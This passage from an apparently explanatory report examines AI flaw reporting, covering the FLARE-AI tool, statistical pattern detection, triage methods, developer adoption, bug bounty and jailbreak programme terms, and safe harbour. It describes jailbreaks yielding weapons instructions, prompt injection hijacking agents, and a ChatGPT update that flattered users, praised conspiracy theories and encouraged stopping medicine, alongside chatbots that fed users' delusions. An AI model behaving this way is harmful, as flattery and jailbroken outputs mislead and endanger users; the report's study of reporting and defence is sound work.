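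A flaw-reporting tool such as FLARE-AI covers only the first part. Developers generally deal with bug reports one at a time, whereas Dai and colleagues want to find problems that are visible only across many reports.

Dai and colleagues compare two American reporting systems. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes complaints to banks, which must respond to each one. Academics have found worrying patterns in the complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or new law that resulted from such analysis. The Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) is designed to find patterns. Its analysts look for side effects that people report unusually often after a particular vaccine, then investigate whether the vaccine is the cause.

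Analysts can miss a pattern even in VAERS if they don't group the reports in the right way. After the first COVID-19 vaccinations, doctors noticed cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart. Analysts of the reports established only later that the increased risk appeared to be limited to younger men. Dai and colleagues argue that routine analysis by age and sex could have shown this sooner.

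The main AI example Dai and colleagues give is the update that made ChatGPT excessively flattering in April 2025. Users posted conversations in which it praised conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking medicine, and OpenAI withdrew the update about a week after the complaints began. Dai and colleagues suspect that likes and reposts crudely aggregated the reports. The flattery was funny and affected almost everyone, so the posts spread easily. Stories on Reddit about people who had developed delusions over weeks of conversation led to no comparable public response at the time. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the delusions were also harder to fix, so the comparison doesn't prove that aggregation made the difference.

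#### Testing for a pattern

An administrator who checks the reports every week with an ordinary statistical test will eventually get a false alarm. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, 20 independent checks have a 64% chance of producing at least one. Dai and colleagues describe using sequential tests, which limit the total chance of a false alarm however often the administrator checks.

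One of their earlier methods uses such a test to find groups that an AI system treats unfairly. It assumes a limit on how much groups differ in their likelihood of reporting a problem. For example, suppose applicants over 50 make up 20% of the people a hiring model assesses but send 60% of the complaints. Per person, they complain six times as often as younger applicants. If they are at most twice as likely to report unfair treatment when it happens, they must experience it at least three times as often. If they could be six times as likely to report it, the difference in reporting could explain the whole gap.

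The sequential test can't verify that assumption. Researchers can sometimes estimate reporting rates from other data, or investigate a random sample of users to find unreported cases. A company could do this more easily than an outsider because it has the usage records.

Dai and colleagues acknowledge that reports may be too noisy or biased to use. People can organise to flood a system with complaints, as they do with reviews of films and games, and those with the most serious problems may never learn that they can report them. An outside administrator may run out of money, and a developer running its own system may withhold embarrassing results. Dai and colleagues know of no public system of this kind in mainstream use for AI, so the argument that one would be valuable still rests mostly on other fields.

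Recipients could look for patterns in FLARE-AI reports if they kept them and could tell which version of a system each one concerned. A developer could combine the reports about its own model. Finding a pattern across several companies would take a shared collection, which FLARE-AI doesn't provide because it is designed not to store reports.

### Which checks are worth the effort

Automatic reproduction looks like the best first step for flaws that a single prompt can trigger. Software at the company could run the prompt 60 times on the reported version and attach the results before an engineer reads the report. That would give a 95% chance of triggering a flaw at least once if it occurs 5% of the time. A coordinator with access to several companies' models could run the same prompt on all of them to help identify transferable flaws. Longpre and colleagues don't propose this, and a coordinator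 would need the companies' permission to test dangerous prompts.

Someone still has to decide which replies are harmful. Automatic scoring did this badly at DEF CON in 2024. Today's models may do better, but engineers should check a sample of their decisions. Automatic reproduction also helps little when a delusion developed over weeks of conversation. In such cases the company needs the original logs and perhaps an interview with the person affected.

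Similarity matching takes little computation and would help most when many near-identical reports arrive at once. It works best when run by a recipient that already stores reports. FLARE-AI could discard the text and keep only the lists of numbers used for matching, but this would weaken its stateless design because an attacker might recover some of the text from those numbers.

Reputation systems give known reporters priority or open more programmes to them. McGregor and colleagues recommend such a system after seeing reports that contradicted their own data. It would also be harder to evade than curl's bans, because someone who opened a new account would lose the standing earned on the old one. But most ordinary users will report a flaw only once and have no record. A company that read trusted reporters' submissions first and never reached the rest would miss the man whose chatbot fed his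 delusions. Recipients should therefore use reputation to decide which reports to read first, and set aside some time for newcomers and anonymous reporters.

Expert panels are the most expensive check, and the most useful when people disagree about whether something is a flaw. McGregor and colleagues compare each decision to a small peer review. A company can't convene a panel for each of thousands of reports, but it could do so for severe cases and appeals. The panel should include people from outside the company, since the developer has an interest in calling a flaw expected behaviour. It also needs relevant experts, such as a doctor for reports of bad medical advice. McGregor and colleagues suggest that a company without experts to judge reports about a particular use should consider prohibiting that use and training the model to refuse it.

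Since 26 October 2026, curl has also asked people to file vulnerabilities of low or medium severity publicly, so that anyone can help assess them. It keeps only the more serious ones private. This gives attackers slightly more time to exploit the minor flaws. For AI, this approach would suit reports of flattery or bias better than working jailbreaks, because discussing flattery or bias openly would give attackers little to use and could bring in people who have experienced the harm.

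## Whether developers and coordinators adopt the tools

FLARE-AI's team worked with most of the large AI developers, and the paper and launch announcement mention several of them by name. This doesn't mean that those companies use the tool. An organisation can be involved at five levels:

1. Consultation: it gives advice on the design.
2. Agreement: it agrees to receive reports.
3. Integration: it connects its software to FLARE-AI, so that reports arrive in the system its staff already use.
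4. Action: its staff check the reports, then fix the flaws or warn others.
5. Publication: it tells the public what it received and what it did.

The levels don't have to come in this order. A company with no connection to FLARE-AI can fix a flaw after reading an emailed report, and a company that invites reports may ignore them. In October 2025 Rich Barton-Cooper, who co-wrote AI Frontiers' article on jailbreak disclosure, emailed a jailbreak to the safety address of xAI, now SpaceXAI. The email included redacted evidence that the company's model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, but Barton-Cooper got only an automated reply.

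### How far seven organisations have gone

The table shows the highest level for which there is public evidence. The numbers of experts come from Longpre and colleagues.

| Organisation | Experts consulted | Other involvement | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2 | The paper calls it a collaborator | Consultation |
| Anthropic | 2 | The paper calls it a collaborator | Consultation |
| Google | 1 | An employee is a co-author of the paper | Consultation |
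| Hugging Face | 1 | An employee, Avijit Ghosh, co-led the project | Consultation, and help with building the tool |
| CERT/CC | 2 | Two colleagues from its institute are co-authors, and one connected VINCE to FLARE-AI | Integration |
| MITRE | 1 | The paper calls it a collaborator | Consultation |
| AI Incident Database | 1 | Sean McGregor, of the nonprofit that maintains it, is a co-author | Consultation |

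CERT/CC has gone furthest toward adopting the tools. Carnegie Mellon University credits Greg Strom, a software engineer at its Software Engineering Institute, with the work that connects FLARE-AI to VINCE, CERT/CC's platform for handling cases. The university says experts "will review" the reports that arrive. The connection is well documented, but there is no public evidence yet that CERT/CC has handled a real case from FLARE-AI.

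Some of the other six may be further along than the table shows. Longpre and colleagues write that several collaborators have committed to integrate with the delivery system, and that the partners in their workflow diagram represent real commitments. They don't identify these collaborators in the text. Zhu and colleagues write that a few organisations, which they don't name, have agreed to receive reports from the demo.

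The paper describes automatic delivery to dozens of possible recipients, but the July 2026 demo delivered to only a few, so the paper is best read as a description of the finished design.

Part of the difference may be deliberate. The team could probably have reached dozens of companies on the first day by emailing their public reporting addresses. Waiting for recipients to agree shortens the list, but it should also mean that somebody expects the reports.

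### The position in late 2026

As of early December 2026, there was no known list of active recipients, count of reports or fix traced to a FLARE-AI report. The live site, the code repository or the recipients' own records may contain some of this information, so its absence here doesn't prove that nobody uses the tool. In August, AI Frontiers described the project as early-stage and dependent on AI companies choosing to take part.

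FLARE-AI is stateless, meaning it doesn't keep reports, so its use is harder to measure. *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly* (Knight, 2026) compares it to Downdetector, a website that collects users' reports of online service outages and can therefore show how many people have reported a problem. FLARE-AI's operators could still publish monthly totals for each type of flaw and each recipient, and CERT/CC could say how many of its cases began with a FLARE-AI report.

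Tracing a fix would take more cooperation, because a company would have to say publicly that it had changed something in response to a report. For security vulnerabilities, the natural place to say so is a CVE entry. Lindsey Cerkovnik of CISA, which sponsors the CVE programme, said in April that AI companies "should be better represented" in it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). By then 502 organisations could issue CVE numbers. If AI companies participated more, there might be more public records of fixes, but not of fixes for bias or flattery, which the programme doesn't cover.

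### What developers offer instead

AI companies that don't use FLARE-AI may still accept reports through their own programmes. A bug bounty pays for valid reports, while a vulnerability disclosure programme accepts them without paying.

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the policies of 264 AI vendors up to August 2025. They took the vendors' names from product lists by Gartner, a market research company. The sample includes companies that make AI models, applications and development tools, but not those that only put a chatbot on their website.

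Piao and colleagues found no public reporting channel at 96 of the vendors (36%). About 40% ran a bug bounty, 16% had a disclosure programme without rewards, and 21 gave only a contact address. Only 48 vendors (18%) mentioned AI flaws in their policies.

Companies that make general-purpose models did better than the rest. Only 8% had no reporting channel, and 48% mentioned AI flaws or included AI products. Among vendors of data science and machine-learning platforms, 68% had no channel. FLARE-AI can help people find a company's reporting address, but many of these companies don't have one.

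Piao and colleagues sort the vendors into three groups. The 46 "proactive" vendors explain how to report AI flaws, although eight of them, including OpenAI, send at least some of these reports to a separate channel that offers no rewards. The 115 "silent" vendors accept reports but don't mention AI. The 103 "restrictive" vendors exclude AI flaws or have no reporting channel.

A company may fix AI flaws even if its policy doesn't mention them. Cursor's policy didn't, yet the company fixed a vulnerability to prompt injection, an attack in which planted text hijacks an AI system. The study covers what companies write in their policies, so it can't show how they handle the reports they receive.

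#### Which flaws are in scope

The next table shows how often the policies include or exclude some common kinds of flaw.

| Kind of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction, or copying a model through its outputs | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

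The counts are small because most policies don't mention AI flaws. Still, vendors are more willing to accept flaws that resemble ordinary security problems. The most common reasons they give for excluding a kind of AI flaw are that it has no demonstrable impact (eight vendors) and that it is expected behaviour (seven). Five say such flaws can't be reproduced reliably, and two say they can't be patched.

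These limits matter for FLARE-AI because it accepts every kind of flaw. Of the public incidents that Piao and colleagues linked to vendors in their sample, 41% involved discrimination, toxic content or misinformation, but only 5% of all the vendors in the sample accepted reports of such problems. News coverage influences which incidents become public, so the 41% doesn't measure how common these harms are. Still, even a complete report about a biased hiring model may reach a company whose policy is to reject it. To benefit from FLARE-AI's broad scope, companies would have to widen their own policies as well as connect their software.

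Piao and colleagues also recommend that companies using someone else's model either forward relevant reports to its developer or tell reporters which model they use. Either step would help the airline customer in the earlier example, who doesn't know which company's model gave the dangerous answer. It would also take the airline much less work than integrating with FLARE-AI.

#### OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

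The three developers pay for reports of some AI flaws and exclude others. The table describes their main programmes in the second half of 2026. An NDA (non-disclosure agreement) is a contract that requires secrecy.

| Programme | Accepts | Reward | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Security Bug Bounty | Security vulnerabilities | Up to $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses | Responsible disclosure |
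| OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty | Hijacked AI agents, leaked company information, evasion of account bans | Up to $7,500 | No NDA in the announcement |
| OpenAI's Bio Bounty | Universal jailbreaks for biological risks | $50,000 | NDA |
| Anthropic's weapons bounty | Jailbreaks for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Paid | NDA; publication only with consent |
| Anthropic's Cyber Jailbreak programme | Jailbreaks that get help with cyberattacks from Claude Fable 5 | None | No NDA; publication at an agreed time |
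| Google's AI bounty | Security vulnerabilities in AI products, but not jailbreaks | Paid | Coordinated disclosure |

OpenAI raised its security rewards in November. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026), a critical vulnerability in a core product normally earns up to $30,000, and only exceptional ones earn $100,000 before bonuses. High-quality reports now earn a multiple of the basic reward, which gives reporters a reason to include a reliable demonstration. FLARE-AI can only encourage them to fill in optional fields.

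OpenAI (2026) launched its Safety Bug Bounty in March. The program excludes jailbreaks, but OpenAI may reward other flaws that lead directly to user harm and have a specific remedy. A prompt that reliably makes an agent send out private files would fit these criteria well. A chatbot that slowly encourages a delusion does serious harm, but it would be harder to fit because the remedy may be to retrain the model.

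Researchers have to apply to a private programme to report the most dangerous jailbreaks. OpenAI (2026) made its Bio Bounty permanent in July. The programme accepts applications continuously and has doubled its top reward to $50,000. Participants sign an NDA that covers all prompts, replies, findings and communications, according to AI Frontiers. Anthropic forbids participants in its weapons bounty to disclose even resolved jailbreaks outside the programme without its express consent.

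These terms are hard to combine with a tool that sends one report to several companies. Suppose a researcher finds a jailbreak that makes both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models give instructions for making a pathogen. Reporting it through OpenAI's private programme could earn $50,000, but the NDA may prevent the researcher from warning Anthropic. AI Frontiers calls the legal position ambiguous. Reporting it through FLARE-AI first would warn both companies but probably wouldn't earn the reward, because OpenAI uses a separate platform for bounty submissions and takes them from people it has already accepted. The bounty therefore gives the researcher a strong reason to tell only OpenAI.

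Some secrecy is justified, since a working jailbreak for biological weapons could help someone cause enormous harm. But the NDAs could let researchers share flaws with affected developers and government agencies, as AI Frontiers proposes. They could also let researchers publish a general account once the company has fixed the flaw or a set period has passed.

Anthropic's Cyber Jailbreak programme already works much like this. Anyone can submit a report, and participants may send the same jailbreak to other affected companies. AI Frontiers attributes the difference from the weapons bounty to outside pressure. Anthropic opened the cyber programme after the US government reportedly suspended access to Fable 5 over its cyber capabilities. This is only one case, and the explanation comes from people campaigning for reform, but it suggests that companies can accept more open terms when they have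 a strong reason to.

Google's policies, as quoted by Piao and colleagues, exclude jailbreaks because a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and because preventing jailbreaks completely may be infeasible. The first reason is convincing for a rude poem but not for weapons instructions, which can harm people who never used the chatbot. Google directs users to reporting options inside its products instead. Barton-Cooper and co-author Adam Gleave tried both options, a thumbs-down button that gave no acknowledgement and a legal form that came with no promise of action. Neither had a place to explain how a jailbreak worked.

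### Why a company might join or stay out

The best reason for a company to join FLARE-AI is to learn about flaws earlier. If someone finds a jailbreak in a competitor's model and FLARE-AI also sends the report to Anthropic, Anthropic can test its own model before the jailbreak becomes public. The benefit grows as more companies join, so the first to join benefit least. FLARE-AI's team has tried to make early adoption easier by connecting existing reporting systems instead of asking companies to replace them.

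Large companies may prefer to look for flaws themselves. OpenAI's engineers use its models to find vulnerabilities and test fixes, and OpenAI announced in November that researchers from Cathedral, a security company, would join its next internal security sprint. Such work can reduce the need for outside reports of ordinary security bugs, but it is less likely to reveal that a chatbot has reinforced someone's delusions over several weeks.

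#### The cost of reading reports

Every report takes staff time. Rumman Chowdhury, founder and CEO of Humane Intelligence PBC, told Knight that FLARE-AI could help many developers set up reporting, but warned about a flood of reports, many of them minor. Open-source projects have already had this problem with AI-generated reports. A company that limits how many reports it accepts can miss an important one. The Decoder's *A real macOS flaw worth $200K went unreported* describes how Apple's cap on submissions from each researcher stopped the Italian start-up Bynario from reporting a serious flaw. Apple later contacted Bynario.

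FLARE-AI uses conditional questions and machine-readable fields to make reports easier to sort. These should save time on each valid report, but they do little to stop invalid ones. A company worried about receiving too many reports could start by accepting only those that include steps to reproduce the flaw, and check a sample of the rest to see what it was missing.

#### Liability and competitors

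A record of a known flaw can also help people sue. AI Frontiers cites legal scholars who warned in 2024 that companies might avoid documenting risks because the documents could later help prove negligence. A report may also start a legal deadline for telling a regulator. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* raises similar questions about liability and confidentiality for companies considering joining the Gold Eagle clearinghouse.

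Staying out of FLARE-AI gives a company limited protection from liability, because the reporter can still email the company and CERT/CC can contact it about the same flaw. Ignoring those messages could look worse in court than investigating promptly. AI Frontiers suggests that fear of liability may explain companies' silence, but doesn't show that it led any particular company to ignore a report.

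Developers may also worry that competitors will learn about their weaknesses. Google could learn from a shared report that a jailbreak works on Claude before Anthropic has fixed it. Longpre and colleagues answer that participation is voluntary and the reporter chooses the recipients, but a developer still can't stop an outsider from telling its competitors.

Still, the Frontier Model Forum has arranged an information-sharing agreement among its members, which include competitors such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. AI Frontiers asks the members to publish how much they use the agreement. If they already exchange jailbreaks regularly, FLARE-AI would be less useful to them than to smaller companies outside the group.

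#### Small companies

Small companies could gain the most from shared warnings, but Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that these companies face higher barriers to adoption. Under the planned design, a recipient can set up a webhook, a web address to which FLARE-AI automatically sends each new report. The company then needs software to check that the message is genuine, interpret its fields and create a case for an engineer. A large developer can probably add this software to its existing system, but a start-up with five employees may not have one.

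A small company could instead receive reports by email, an option the proposed design includes. It could read them by hand and build a connection only if enough arrived, but it would still need someone to monitor the inbox and assess the flaws. A coordinator could help by checking reports of flaws that affect many small companies and sending each company a short warning with the fix.

#### Who stands behind the tool

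Chowdhury is also concerned about whether credible and authoritative organisations back such a scheme. FLARE-AI's partner for security vulnerabilities, CERT/CC, is well known to software companies, but no organisation with a comparable role has publicly taken on FLARE-AI's reports of bias, flattery or harm to mental health.

Knight suggests that H.R. 9333, the House bill on AI flaw reporting, could give government backing to an effort like FLARE-AI. Members of FLARE-AI's team consulted on the bill, so their support for it isn't independent. They argue that a public database would encourage developers to fix flaws and let users compare the safety of different systems. The first effect is plausible, but comparing safety would require more than counts of reports, which don't measure harm. The bill's programme is voluntary, so it wouldn't make developers join FLARE-AI.

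### Safe harbour

In a safe harbour, a company can promise not to close good-faith researchers' accounts as well as not to sue them. The promise about accounts is especially important for AI research, because outsiders usually can't study a closed model without access to the company's service.

People who test AI models often have to do things that the terms of service forbid. A researcher can't show that a safeguard fails without asking for something the model is supposed to refuse. Bugcrowd, which runs reporting programmes for companies and has a commercial interest in more of them, also warns that terms may prohibit reverse engineering or automated data collection. It agrees with Longpre and Appel that broad interpretations of such terms can deter people from looking for flaws.

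Piao and colleagues found safe-harbour clauses in 67% of the policies that mention AI and 18% of those that don't. That is about 54 of the 264 vendors, or one in five. AI Frontiers points out that security programmes often exclude jailbreaks, so even a safe-harbour clause may not protect someone who tests for them.

FLARE-AI can complicate this problem. If a researcher sends a jailbreak to three developers, a promise from one doesn't bind the other two. The report may contain prompts that broke each company's rules, along with the researcher's email address. The researcher may therefore report only to the company with the clearest promise, leaving the flaw unfixed in the others' models.

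The form already links to the policies of the affected developers. It could also show, beside each recipient's name, whether the company offers a safe harbour and which flaws the safe harbour covers. That wouldn't create any new protection, but reporters would know what they were risking before they sent a report.

The best solution would be for all developers that receive reports to make the same promise. It would need to cover safety research as well as security research, and specify what researchers may do with dangerous outputs. It would still have limits, because a company can't promise that prosecutors or other companies won't act against researchers.

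No one has measured how many more flaws people would report under such a promise. The evidence comes mainly from researchers' accounts and software security, where safe harbours are more familiar. Piao and colleagues suggest studying the experiences of people who look for AI flaws. A developer could learn more by extending its safe harbour to jailbreaks and comparing the number of valid reports before and after.

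### Funding and maintenance

The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which reposted the launch announcement by Zhu and colleagues, says it contributed to FLARE-AI and supports its development, but doesn't say whether this support includes money. The paper names no funder, and neither it nor the announcement gives a budget or names an organisation responsible for running the service long term. The project's lead authors come from MIT, Northeastern University, Harvard and Hugging Face, so its upkeep may depend on people who have other work.

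Besides fixing bugs, maintainers will have to keep entries current, because companies change their products, policies and reporting addresses, and an outdated entry could send a report to an inbox that nobody reads. They will also have to keep the connections to recipients working, block abuse and answer people whose reports fail to arrive. This work continues even if nobody adds new features.

Because the code is open, outsiders can inspect how the form chooses recipients. If the original team stopped, another organisation could take over the project, provided the licence allows it. The new operator would still have to get recipients to accept its reports, and it might need new credentials for the connection to VINCE.

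A reporter can't confirm from the published code alone that the server keeps no copy of a report, because the website may run a different version. An outside audit of the live service would provide better evidence.

FLARE-AI's report format depends on the project's website, which hosts the definitions of its terms for AI flaws and is used in each report's identifier. If the site closed, people could still read saved reports, but software might no longer be able to look up what the fields meant. Depositing a copy of the definitions with a university library or a standards body would be a cheap way to prevent this.
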